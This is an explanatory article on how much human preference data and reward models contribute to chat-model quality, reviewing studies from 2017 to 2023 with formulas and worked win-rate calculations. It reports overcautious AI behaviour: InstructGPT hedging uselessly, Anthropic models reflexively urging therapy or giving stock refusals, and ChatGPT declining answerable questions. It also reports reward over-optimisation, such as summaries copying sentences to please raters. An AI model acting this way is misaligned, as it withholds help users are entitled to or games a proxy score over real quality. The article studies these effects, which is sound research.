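# How much human preference data and reward models contribute to the conversational quality of chat models

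## How a chat model is trained and how its conversation is judged

A chat model is a language model that answers people in conversation, as ChatGPT and Claude do. Developers first train a large network to predict the next word across trillions of words of text, then train it on example answers, and usually train it again on people's choices between competing answers. The best-known form of this last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which drew wide attention when ChatGPT was released in 2022. People have argued since then about how much it matters. Some hold that human raters' choices made these systems pleasant and useful to talk to, while others think the pretrained network already had nearly all of the quality and the raters refined it slightly. Judging between these views requires knowing what each stage changes and what people measure when they call one conversation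 better than another.

### One message through three stages

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook by a researcher who has trained several open chat models, uses the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. How a model responds to that message depends on how far its training has gone.

Pretraining produces a network called the base model. Lambert's *Lecture 1*, from the accompanying course, puts the usual training text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) or more. The base model is already fluent and has most of its knowledge of the world, but it has only learned to continue text. It might follow the panicking user's sentence with another sentence in the same voice, a stranger's reply from a forum, or a row of links to similar posts, because all of these occur on real web pages.

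Lambert's book shows how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both correctly named George W. Bush. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave Bush's dates in office and stopped.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers collect prompts with good answers, which people or other models have written, and train the base model to reproduce those answers one token at a time. If x is the prompt, y the example answer and π the probability that the model assigns, training reduces

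loss = − Σ log π(next token of y | x, the tokens of y so far)

After SFT, the model replies to the panicking user, but it may only say curtly that they'll be fine and should practise their slides and go to bed. Wolfe's *The Story of RLHF* describes a weakness of SFT. The training maximises the likelihood of text that a human wrote, while the developer wants text that a human would find good. A clumsy phrase in an example answer counts as much as the useful advice next to it, and the model never sees a bad answer marked as bad.

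Preference training works on whole answers. The model writes two replies to the panicking user, and a rater picks one. The rater might reject the curt reply and choose one that admits the situation is stressful and suggests a single practice run. The two replies and the rater's choice form a preference pair. Training on many such pairs makes answers like the chosen ones more likely and answers like the rejected ones less likely. The rater only has to recognise the better reply, which for many kinds of writing is far easier than writing it.

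In Lambert's summary, SFT gives the model the question-and-answer form, and preference training makes the answers warm and engaging. This fairly describes how developers have used the two stages, but the method doesn't require it, because example answers can be warm too. Much of the dispute is about how far good examples can replace raters' judgments.

Current training recipes also include reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answer to a mathematics problem or runs the code it wrote. In the talk *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (March 2026), Lambert describes computing effort as moving towards this stage while work on human preferences evolves more slowly. This stage uses no preference pairs, but two chat models can also differ because of it.

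### From choices to a score

Raters cannot sit beside the model and judge each of the many answers it writes during training. In RLHF a second network, the reward model, stands in for them. Developers usually make it from the SFT model: they remove the layer that predicts the next token and put in one that outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer. To connect these numbers with raters' choices they use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

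P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose the warm reply scores 2.4 and the curt one 1.4. The gap is 1, so the reward model predicts that raters will choose the warm reply 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73%, of the time. A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Scores of 102.4 and 101.4 would also give 73%, because the prediction depends only on the gap. The reward scale therefore has no meaningful zero, and its scores rank answers to the same prompt without showing whether any of them is good.

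Training the reward model means choosing its parameters so that it assigns high probability to the choices that raters actually made. For each pair the loss is

loss = − log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss in the example is 0.31 if the rater chose the warm reply and 1.31 if the rater chose the curt one. In the second case, training pushes the two scores closer together. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that the contractors who compared answers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. When raters disagree about a pair, the average loss is lowest at the gap in scores that matches their split. If 73 raters in 100 would choose the warm reply, that gap is about 1.

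The last step trains the chat model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy. It writes answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here π is the policy and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model it started from, normally the SFT model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from that copy. It is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over answers generated by the policy. The number β sets the weight of this KL penalty. Developers include the penalty because the reward model was trained on a limited range of answers, and without it the policy would eventually produce odd text that scores well but that no rater would like. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) targets the same objective but trains the policy directly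 on the preference pairs, with no separate reward model.

This objective has an exact solution, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets out:

best policy(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

In words, the best policy reweights the starting model's answers, multiplying the probability of each by a factor that grows with its reward. An answer with zero probability under the starting model still has zero probability afterwards, however much raters would have liked it. Real training runs only approach this solution, but the formula explains a good deal about why experiments on preference training disagree.

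### How people and machines judge a conversation

The most common measure of conversational quality uses pairwise comparisons, as does the preference data used in training. A judge sees two models' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one by their own criteria. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins.

Researchers who want to know why an answer was preferred ask for ratings by attribute. The lists vary, but most attributes concern whether the answer did what the user wanted, covered the whole request, stayed on topic, read clearly and struck the right tone. In *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025), human experts and language models score conversations for comprehensiveness, staying on topic and naturalness. A reply loses marks for naturalness if it sounds scripted, repeats itself or misses the user's mood. The survey *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation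 of Chatbots* (2021) lists readability first. Doing what the user wanted is the hardest of these attributes to reduce to a rule. Lambert's 2026 talk compares two accurate answers to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. One describes the Apollo program and a spacecraft's descent. Only the other suits the child, because it describes a special rocket and two astronauts who walked around and came home.

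Some qualities show up only over several turns. For *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), crowdworkers chatted with one of 28 versions of a model for six turns, then answered eight questions about it, including whether it had listened, asked questions or repeated itself. The 2021 survey left engagingness off its list on the grounds that a rater cannot judge it from one response. Much of the evidence on preference training has the same limitation because it comes from comparisons of single answers. The InstructGPT raters assessed accuracy separately, giving each answer an overall grade from 1 to 7 and marking invented facts in another column.

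The judges may be paid raters, members of the public or another language model. Paid raters with written instructions judged InstructGPT. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), users compare the answers of two models without knowing which models they are. Lambert lists MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard as early tests in which an AI judge such as GPT-4 replaced human raters to save money. Each kind of judge has its own preferences, so a win rate means little unless the reader knows which kind of judge produced it.

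Voting sites usually turn win rates into ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If model A stands D points above model B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points gives a 64% win rate, and a lead of 200 gives 76%. The lead D that corresponds to a win rate p is D = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p)). This is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, and a reward gap of 1 equals about 174 Elo points. The conversion is useful because equal increases in win rate don't represent equal increases in strength. Going from 50% to 60% takes 70 Elo points, while going from 85% to 95% takes about 210.

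Small differences on any of these measures may not reflect real differences between the models. Lambert reports that most evaluations of trained models in the Olmo 3 project had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 1.5 points, even when the evaluation set-up stayed the same. Changing the prompts or sampling settings can move scores further.

### What "contribution" means

The contribution of preference training is the difference in judged quality between two models that differ only in whether they had it. Both start from the same base model, train on the same example answers, and are judged on the same prompts by the same judges. Similarly, the contribution of model size is the difference in judged quality between two models of different sizes trained in the same way.

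Defined this way, a contribution depends on the starting model, and the reweighting formula shows how strongly. In the example of the panicking user, if the reward gap between the warm and the curt reply is still 1 and β is 0.25, preference training multiplies the odds of the warm reply by e^4, or about 55. If the SFT model gave the warm reply 10% of the time, the best policy gives it 86% of the time, a gain of 76 percentage points. A starting rate of 1% rises to 36%, a gain of 35 points, and a starting rate of 50% rises to 98%, a gain of 48 points. The raters, the reward model and the penalty are the same in all three cases.

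The share of improvement credited to preference training also depends on whether it is counted before or after model size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that preference training raises a small SFT model's Elo rating from 1000 to 1150 and a larger one's from 1100 to 1350. The worst and best models are 350 points apart. Counting preference training first credits it with 150 of those points, or 43%, while counting size first credits it with 250, or 71%. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because preference training adds more to the larger model, so there is no fixed percentage split between scale and preference training. These rating scales also have no zero, so total quality can't be measured and no percentage of it can be calculated.

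Lambert thinks the base model sets a ceiling and later training brings the chat model up towards it. If he is right, asking for the share of each is a little like asking how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. Training compute can be divided into percentages, but they don't measure how much each stage contributes to the result. For example, by Lambert's figures, the reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 5% as many GPU hours as its pretraining.

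The order in which developers run the stages makes their effects hard to separate in practice. An SFT model usually writes the answers in the preference pairs, so changing the example answers it was trained on changes the pairs and the resulting reward model. The reward model can also affect the SFT stage. Ouyang and colleagues used its scores to decide which version of their SFT model to keep, so the raters' preferences influenced even their baseline without preference training.

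Real comparisons seldom meet the definition in full. Chat models from different companies almost always have different base models, so votes on their answers can't separate the effect of the base model from that of later training. Comparisons using a single base model can also mislead. Lambert notes that some models built on the Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 bases improved on benchmarks after reinforcement learning with random rewards, which should be impossible unless the pretraining data already contained material close to the tests. Even with the same base, several parts of later training may change at once. When the Allen Institute revised the later training of its OLMoE Instruct model and left most of the pretraining unchanged, the benchmark average rose from 35 to 48, but that gain reflects all of the later training, not just preference training.

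Better prompts and better example answers can be mistaken for an effect of preference training. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, its base model, 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt with worked examples before the user's request. The prompt reduced the gap by nearly half, from about 300 Elo points to about 155. Example answers can also hide the influence of preference training. If a finished chat model wrote them, an "SFT-only" model trained on them has indirectly learned the preferences of that chat model's raters.

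Length is a simpler confound but a persistent one, because judges often favour longer answers. Wolfe recounts that researchers in early work on summaries held every summary to 48 tokens for this reason. Few studies of open conversation can do the same, because a good answer can range from a line to a page depending on the question.

If the people who labelled the training pairs also grade the finished model, a high win rate may show only that the model has learned to please those people. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to do both jobs, so it also brought in a second group who had produced no training data. The second group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which is evidence against this concern, though they came from the same contracting firms. The same concern applies when an AI model both labels the training pairs and grades the answers.

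## The first tests of preference training against model size, 2017 to 2022

RLHF began with systems that don't use language. Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on people's choices between pairs of short clips of behaviour in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). Their network assigned a reward to every moment of a clip, as described in *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for such methods, and the two clips' total rewards then went into the Bradley–Terry formula. A chat model's reward model, by contrast, scores only the whole answer. Christiano's team estimated that 5,000 choices took about five hours of work, or one every 3.6 seconds, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage.

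Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI applied preference training to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. With only 5,000 comparisons, they trained a language model to continue passages in a cheerful or physically descriptive style. The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 comparisons, the models copied whole sentences from the source and skipped irrelevant openings. Raters liked these summaries very much, but the researchers suspected that the raters were relying on simple rules of thumb. Comparing two texts takes time, and a copied sentence is a safe choice for a hurried rater because it can't misstate its source.

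### Summaries from small and large models

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues first improved the labelling. They trained their raters, answered questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. On a subset of the comparisons, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. With better labels, they could directly compare the effects of preference training and model size.

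The researchers used 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a summary of 24 to 48 tokens by the person who wrote the post. They fine-tuned pretrained models of several sizes, up to 13 billion parameters, to reproduce these summaries. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network, and their count is the usual measure of its size.) Raters compared 64,832 pairs of summaries, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. The researchers then used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to train two of the supervised models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, against reward models of the same size. In the final test, raters chose between a model's summary and the Reddit user's own.

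Human evaluators preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model with preference training to those written by Reddit users 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a supervised model ten times as large only 43% of the time. These rates put the small model 78 Elo points above the Reddit users and the large one 49 points below them, a gap of about 127 points. The 6.7-billion-parameter model with preference training did even better.

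The supervised models learned to write like the Reddit users, so even a model that imitated those users perfectly would only tie with them and score about 50%, however large it was. At 43%, the big model was already close to that limit. The experiment therefore partly measured the difference between the judgement of Reddit users summarizing their own posts and that of paid raters whom researchers had coached for months. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison would have had raters spend the same amount of time writing excellent summaries for a supervised model to learn from, which they considered prohibitively expensive.

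Length also explained about a third of the gap between the supervised and preference-trained models at 6.7 billion parameters. The preference-trained models wrote longer summaries, close to the 48-token limit, and longer summaries cover more of the post. After a correction for length, raters still preferred the preference-trained model's summaries to those written by Reddit users about 65% of the time.

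Preference training improved every quality that raters graded separately, and it improved coverage most. Every model, including those without preference training, scored highly for coherence. Raters gave full marks overall to 45% of the larger preference-trained model's summaries, against 20% for the supervised model of the same size.

The cleanest look at size and preference training together comes from a side experiment, in which the researchers gave the Reddit-trained models news articles to summarise. Raters graded overall quality from 1 to 7:

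| Training | 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only, with worked examples in the prompt | 4.11 | 4.60 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on Reddit summaries | 4.26 | 4.41 |
| Supervised fine-tuning and preference training on Reddit summaries | 4.86 | 5.25 |

Preference training added 0.60 points to the small model and 0.84 to the large one. Making the model five times larger added 0.15 points to the supervised version and 0.39 to the preference-trained version. Each change added more when combined with the other, so again the gain can't be divided into fixed shares. Length also inflates the effect of preference training here. The larger preference-trained model averaged 175 characters and its supervised counterpart 127. Those 48 extra characters are worth between 0.2 and 0.4 points, depending on which model's relation between length and score one applies.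 Even after the larger deduction, preference training raised the score at least as much as the fivefold increase in size.

The larger model summarized news slightly worse after supervised fine-tuning on Reddit posts than when prompted with worked examples. Training on raters' comparisons carried over to news much better, even though the comparisons also concerned Reddit posts. A reward model can learn more generally what readers want from a summary, whereas a model trained to reproduce one site's summaries picks up that site's habits.

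How did the preference-trained models improve? Stiennon and colleagues also tried a method that leaves the supervised model as it is. They sampled N summaries from it, scored each with the reward model and kept the best. At the same average reward, raters judged these selected summaries to be about as good as those from a model that had gone through reinforcement learning. Picking the best of N shifts the output away from the supervised model by

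KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

which gives 1.2 for N = 8 and 5.2 for N = 512. For a given reward, reinforcement learning shifted the model further than selection did, and the two final models ended at a KL of 14 and 18. Good summaries were thus already among the things that the supervised model could write, at least up to the quality that selection reached, and the comparisons helped to find them.

The size of the reward model also matters. In trials with reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. A reward model starts from a pretrained network, so some of the benefit that people credit to human preferences comes from pretraining.

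### Chatbots that improved with size

While OpenAI was working on summaries, Google built two chatbots whose results support the case for scale. The first was Meena, described in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020). Google trained this 2.6-billion-parameter network only to predict the next token of public social media conversations. Raters then answered two yes-or-no questions about each reply: whether it made sense, and whether it was specific to what the other person had just said. Google included the second question because a reply like "I don't know" makes sense almost anywhere.

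Across the chatbots tested, the share of sensible replies accounted for 99% of the variation in how human-like people found them, and the share of specific replies for 89%, though each chatbot supplied only one data point. Versions of Meena that predicted the next token better also gave more sensible and specific replies. Larger networks usually predict better, so this finding suggested that developers could make conversation more human-like by scaling up, without asking people which of two replies they preferred. But the finding was about prediction, and increasing size is only one way to improve it.

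LaMDA, Google's next system, had up to 137 billion parameters. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) describes a training corpus of 1.56 trillion words, which included informal text and examples of conversation. It also reports that raters judged whether LaMDA's replies were sensible, specific and interesting, whether they broke a written safety policy, and how well outside sources supported them. In *LaMDA* (2022), larger models scored better on the first three qualities even without labelled data. Safety and factual support improved much less with size, and gained more from fine-tuning on raters' labels combined with access to outside information.

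Size alone could therefore make a chatbot's replies more sensible and specific, while safety and factual support needed human labels. But LaMDA doesn't show that those labels had to be preferences. As Anthropic's researchers later pointed out, Google's raters judged each reply on its own, and the training was supervised, with no reinforcement learning. The network learned both to write replies and to predict the raters' judgments. LaMDA thus had something close to a reward model but no preference pairs, so it had no preference training under the definition used here.

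### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

Unlike Meena and LaMDA, which were built for conversation, InstructGPT was built to carry out written requests of any kind. OpenAI used the same method for ChatGPT later in 2022. Most of the requests came from customers of OpenAI's API, which gives developers access to its models. Of the prompts used for the reward model, 45.6% asked for a piece of writing such as a story or an advertisement, 12.4% were open questions and 11.2% asked for ideas. Only 8.4% were chat, so InstructGPT, the best-known experiment on human preferences, mostly tested single answers to written instructions.

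The contractors, about 40 in all, had passed a screening test of how well they agreed with the researchers and handled sensitive material. For the supervised stage, they wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, 89% of which they had also written. Half of the answers to these contractor-written prompts had 18 tokens or fewer.

Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on about 33,000 prompts, 80% of them from customers. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. Ranking saves labour because K answers contain K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 preference pairs and nine give 36. But pairs from one ranking share many of the same answers. When the researchers shuffled all pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, learning the particular answers instead of the general pattern. They solved this by processing all the pairs from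 a prompt together and averaging their losses.

OpenAI used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model to train policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Training a 175-billion-parameter reward model took a lot of compute and was sometimes unstable. To test whether the smaller model had only learned the tastes of particular contractors, the researchers divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the choices in the held-out group and 72.4% in the groups used for training. The contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time, so the reward models predicted a contractor's choice roughly as well as another contractor would have.

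Reinforcement learning then used about 31,000 more prompts, all from customers, without human answers or rankings. Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary pretraining text into this stage because without it the model's scores fell on some standard language tests. They call the models trained with this mixture InstructGPT.

This training took little computing compared with pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second. Training the 175-billion-parameter SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, or 0.13% of the pretraining total, and the reinforcement learning run took 60, or 1.6%.

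### What InstructGPT's win rates measure

InstructGPT's best-known result is that raters preferred its smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt contained worked examples. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF improves helpfulness more than a hundredfold increase in model size does.

The comparison is between InstructGPT, which had all of the later training, and GPT-3, which had none. As a base model, GPT-3 often failed to carry out requests. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 produced three more suggestions for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Example answers alone can teach a model to carry out requests, so a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained only on them (SFT) might also have beaten GPT-3. The conclusion about a hundredfold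 increase in model size is therefore sound only if "RLHF" includes training on the contractors' example answers.

Isolating the effect of the reward model requires comparing InstructGPT with the SFT model, both with 175 billion parameters. Raters preferred InstructGPT 73.4% of the time (±2 points). This is the paper's closest measure of the contribution of preference training as defined earlier, and it is substantial.

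The gap between InstructGPT and the SFT model still isn't a pure measure of what the reward model added. Most of the SFT model's training prompts came from contractors, while reinforcement learning used only customers' prompts. The test prompts also came from customers, so they were much more like the ones InstructGPT had trained on. The SFT model had also been trained on very short answers. On a separate toxicity test, raters liked its continuations least, and the researchers suspected that these were very short or degenerate. Better-matched prompts and longer example answers might have closed some of the gap without a reward model.

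The SFT baseline also went through the example answers 16 times, whereas the model that entered reinforcement learning had gone through them twice, with some pretraining text mixed in. This difference probably matters less, because Ouyang and colleagues tried several starting points for reinforcement learning and found that the final result hardly depended on the choice.

Other details favoured the baselines. The researchers used the reward model's scores to help select the SFT model and also to choose GPT-3's prompt. Two of them each spent an hour looking for good sets of worked examples, and they used the set with the highest score. The contractors' instructions put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so InstructGPT had trained on a slightly different standard from the one they judged it by.

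### Why the win rates don't fit one scale

It's tempting to put GPT-3, the SFT model and InstructGPT on one scale and read off what each stage added. The Elo formula turns the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's win rates into the following leads:

| Opponent, also with 175 billion parameters | InstructGPT's win rate | Elo lead | Lead at the ends of the error range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% ± 3 | 301 | 263 to 346 |
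| GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | 71% ± 4 | 156 | 123 to 191 |
| SFT model | 73.4% ± 2 | 176 | 159 to 195 |

By these figures, the SFT model is 20 points below GPT-3 with worked examples, but Ouyang and colleagues report the opposite order. From worst to best, they rank plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with worked examples, the SFT model, and InstructGPT, which adds reinforcement learning. If that ranking is right, InstructGPT should beat GPT-3 with worked examples more often than it beats the SFT model, but it does so slightly less often.

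Chance could explain this conflict, because the error ranges of the two leads overlap, but it can't explain another in the same paper. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions. The FLAN model won 29.8% of its comparisons with the SFT model, which puts it 149 Elo points lower. InstructGPT led the SFT model by 176 points, so it should have led the FLAN model by 325 and won 87% of their comparisons. It won 78%, a lead of 220 points. For the T0 model, the same calculation predicts 88%, and InstructGPT won 79%. Both gaps between prediction and result are well outside the error ranges.

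An Elo scale assumes that one number for each model determines every win rate between them. That assumption fails when raters weigh accuracy, tone and completeness differently from one pair of models to the next. The contractors could also mark answers as tied, which can pull win rates towards 50%, depending on how ties are counted.

These numbers can't be used to divide InstructGPT's improvement into shares, because the FLAN figures show that gaps measured separately can add up to one and a half times the gap measured directly. Crediting the reward-model stage with 176 of the 301 points between GPT-3 and InstructGPT gives a share of 58%, which is unreliable for this reason. The 73.4% win rate doesn't have this problem because it comes from a direct comparison between two models.

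One of the paper's automatic tests does separate the stages at every size, though for a narrower quality. TruthfulQA consists of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. The table gives the percentage of answers that were both true and informative, according to models trained to grade them:

| Training | 1.3 billion | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 19 | 19 | 25 |
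| SFT | 27 | 25 | 27 |
| InstructGPT | 29 | 46 | 69 |
| InstructGPT without pretraining text in the last stage | 52 | 57 | 75 |

When model size increased more than a hundredfold, GPT-3 gained 6 points, the SFT model gained nothing, and InstructGPT gained 40 points. InstructGPT was barely ahead of the SFT model at the smallest size and 42 points ahead at the largest. On this test, neither size nor example answers helped much without the reward model, and the reward model added little to InstructGPT at the smallest size.

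The gain depends on the prompt, however. When the prompt told the models to answer "I have no comment" unless they were certain, the largest InstructGPT, which had become more likely to give that answer, scored 49% and the SFT model scored 26%.

Raters can instil this kind of caution. Ouyang and colleagues had asked contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and they suspected that this was why InstructGPT hedged so much. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that too many factors were involved to predict the outcome. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it described several theories before noting the lack of scientific evidence. Both answers are polite and well organised but of little use. The researchers also thought that the training data contained too few questions with false premises, like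 the one about socks.

### Anthropic's test in open conversation

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic studied a task much closer to ordinary conversation in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers chatted about any subject they liked and picked the better of two replies at every turn before continuing. This produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness. For harmlessness, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which produced another 44,000 comparisons.

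Bai and colleagues used seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the one before. They had no SFT stage with human-written answers. They started instead with context distillation, which trains a model to respond without a prompt as it would with one. Their prompt was full of sample dialogues with a good assistant, and they liken the effect of distilling it to that of simple prompting. Their design therefore shows what preference training adds to a well-prompted base model at each size, but not what it would add to a model fine-tuned on good example answers.

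Crowdworkers chatted with two models at once and chose between their replies, and the researchers fitted Elo ratings to these choices. Ratings rose with size both for the context-distilled models and for those with RLHF. Preference training added about the same number of points to small and large models, a gain the researchers describe as equivalent to a large increase in model size.

If the lines really are parallel, the gain from preference training does not depend on model size, unlike in the news summaries and on TruthfulQA. This conclusion is tentative, because almost all of the comparisons were of replies by 52-billion-parameter models. The reward model had therefore seen little writing like that of the smaller models, which might have gained more from comparisons of their own replies. The crowdworkers also changed during the project, and by the end they were used to better models.

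Bai and colleagues explain the parallel lines by a regularity in their training runs. For much of the training, the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Simple calculus gives a reason to expect this. Suppose that training has moved the policy a small distance d from its start. The KL divergence is at its minimum of zero at the start, so it grows with d², while the reward, which nobody has optimised yet, grows with d itself. Hence

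gain in reward ∝ √KL

and doubling the gain takes four times the KL divergence. When the same reward model scored all the policies, the lines for different sizes had roughly the same slope, so the larger models kept the lead they started with.

The relation held for a long time, which suggests that most of the training stayed within this region of small changes. The researchers note that a policy there behaves much like the original model would if one sampled several of its replies and kept the best, which matches what Stiennon's team found with summaries. They ask whether RLHF teaches a model new skills or concentrates it on part of what it could already do, a question they call subtle and perhaps ill-defined. Their curves fit the second answer better, but they offer this as conjecture.

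The choice of replies to compare had a separate effect on quality. Anthropic trained two 52-billion-parameter models with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One model's comparisons all came from the original context-distilled system. The other's came in equal thirds from that system, from replies selected by an early reward model, and from models already trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. Preferences between two good replies carry information that preferences between mediocre ones lack, but they are harder to predict. The final reward model correctly predicted 74% of comparisons between the original system's replies and 67% of those between the later models' replies.

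The best model beat professional writers in 57% of comparisons, a lead of about 49 Elo points. Bai and colleagues advise caution with this figure, and their data on the raters support this caution. About 20 prolific workers produced most of the comparisons. They agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time and often preferred replies with web addresses that didn't work. Their votes also diverged from the reward model's predictions as training went on, an early example of over-optimisation.

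Preference training could also make conversation worse. At one stage, many of the models urged users to seek therapy or professional help whenever they expressed even slight displeasure. The researchers traced this to the harmlessness data. Workers had marked the worse of two replies, so the models learned what to avoid but had no examples of thoughtful replies to difficult messages. A stock refusal or referral scored well and was easy to learn. Training on a larger proportion of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem. This would have changed the conversation with the panicking user in the earlier example, even though the network and its knowledge stayed the same.

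Small models did worse on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning after RLHF. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did better when they had to answer without worked examples, and as well as before when they were given examples. The exception was TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. Models that had first been trained on code also wrote better Python after training on preferences about ordinary conversation, presumably because they followed instructions better.

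OpenAI had found that preference training could lower test scores even at 175 billion parameters. Without pretraining text in the last stage, the largest model scored 44 on SQuADv2, a reading-comprehension test, compared with GPT-3's 64. Adding the text raised the score to 60. The SFT model scored 58, so the reward model didn't cause all of the loss. The two laboratories used different tests and starting points, so their conflicting results don't show which had the better method. Within Anthropic's series, though, the effect reversed between the small models and the large ones, and Bai and colleagues warned that experiments on small models alone could lead researchers to the wrong conclusion.

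## The dispute over what made ChatGPT work, 2022 and 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview on 30 November 2022. Willison (2023) quotes a report that some employees had bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president announced a million users within five days. By January it had 100 million, according to estimates in MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023).

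Between the original GPT-3 of 2020 and ChatGPT, OpenAI added RLHF, built a better base model, collected training data in the form of conversations and put the result on a free website. Of these changes, RLHF looked like the obvious explanation for ChatGPT's success. People who argued about the changes in 2023 were often explaining two different things: why so many people used ChatGPT, and why its replies were better than GPT-3's.

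### What OpenAI changed after GPT-3

ChatGPT came from a later base model than GPT-3. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) wrote that it fine-tuned ChatGPT from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022. According to OpenAI's model index, OpenAI trained the series on a blend of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021 (passage preserved on the wiki page *GPT-3.5*). OpenAI had not used the name GPT-3.5 publicly before it published the index, so outsiders could easily mistake ChatGPT for GPT-3 with RLHF added.

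ChatGPT's later training followed the same steps as InstructGPT's but used different data. For the supervised stage, trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and could consult a model's suggested replies. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT examples, converted into dialogue. To collect rankings, it picked chatbot messages at random from trainers' conversations with the chatbot, sampled several alternatives for each and asked trainers to rank them. OpenAI repeated this process several times, an approach that had also worked for Anthropic.

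ChatGPT's training data was much closer to how people would use it than InstructGPT's had been, since little of InstructGPT's data was chat. This was true of the data for both the supervised stage and the reward model, so it is hard to credit the benefit to either one.

In its post on ChatGPT, OpenAI says the dialogue format lets the model answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes, challenge false premises and refuse inappropriate requests. It credits RLHF with substantially reducing harmful and untruthful answers. The post includes no measurements for either claim.

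The same post gives a reason why example answers alone might not be enough. The ideal answer depends on what the model knows, but a trainer writes down what the trainer knows. If a trainer's example gives the date of an obscure battle, a model that never learned the date can learn to state dates confidently, and it may then invent them for other battles. In reinforcement learning from human preferences, the model writes its own answers, so a low score for an invented date could teach it to admit that it doesn't know. OpenAI could only partly use this advantage, because it had no source of truth during reinforcement learning, and training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer correctly.

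ChatGPT was often wordy and kept repeating that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. The company blamed over-optimisation and its trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

### text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003

OpenAI released text-davinci-003, a model for developers, two days before ChatGPT. Its predecessor, text-davinci-002, had been available for months. People who had studied OpenAI's model index reported that both models started from GPT-3.5. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 only with supervised training, and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which used a reward model. Comparing the two was the closest anyone could come with public models to measuring what RLHF had added to ChatGPT.

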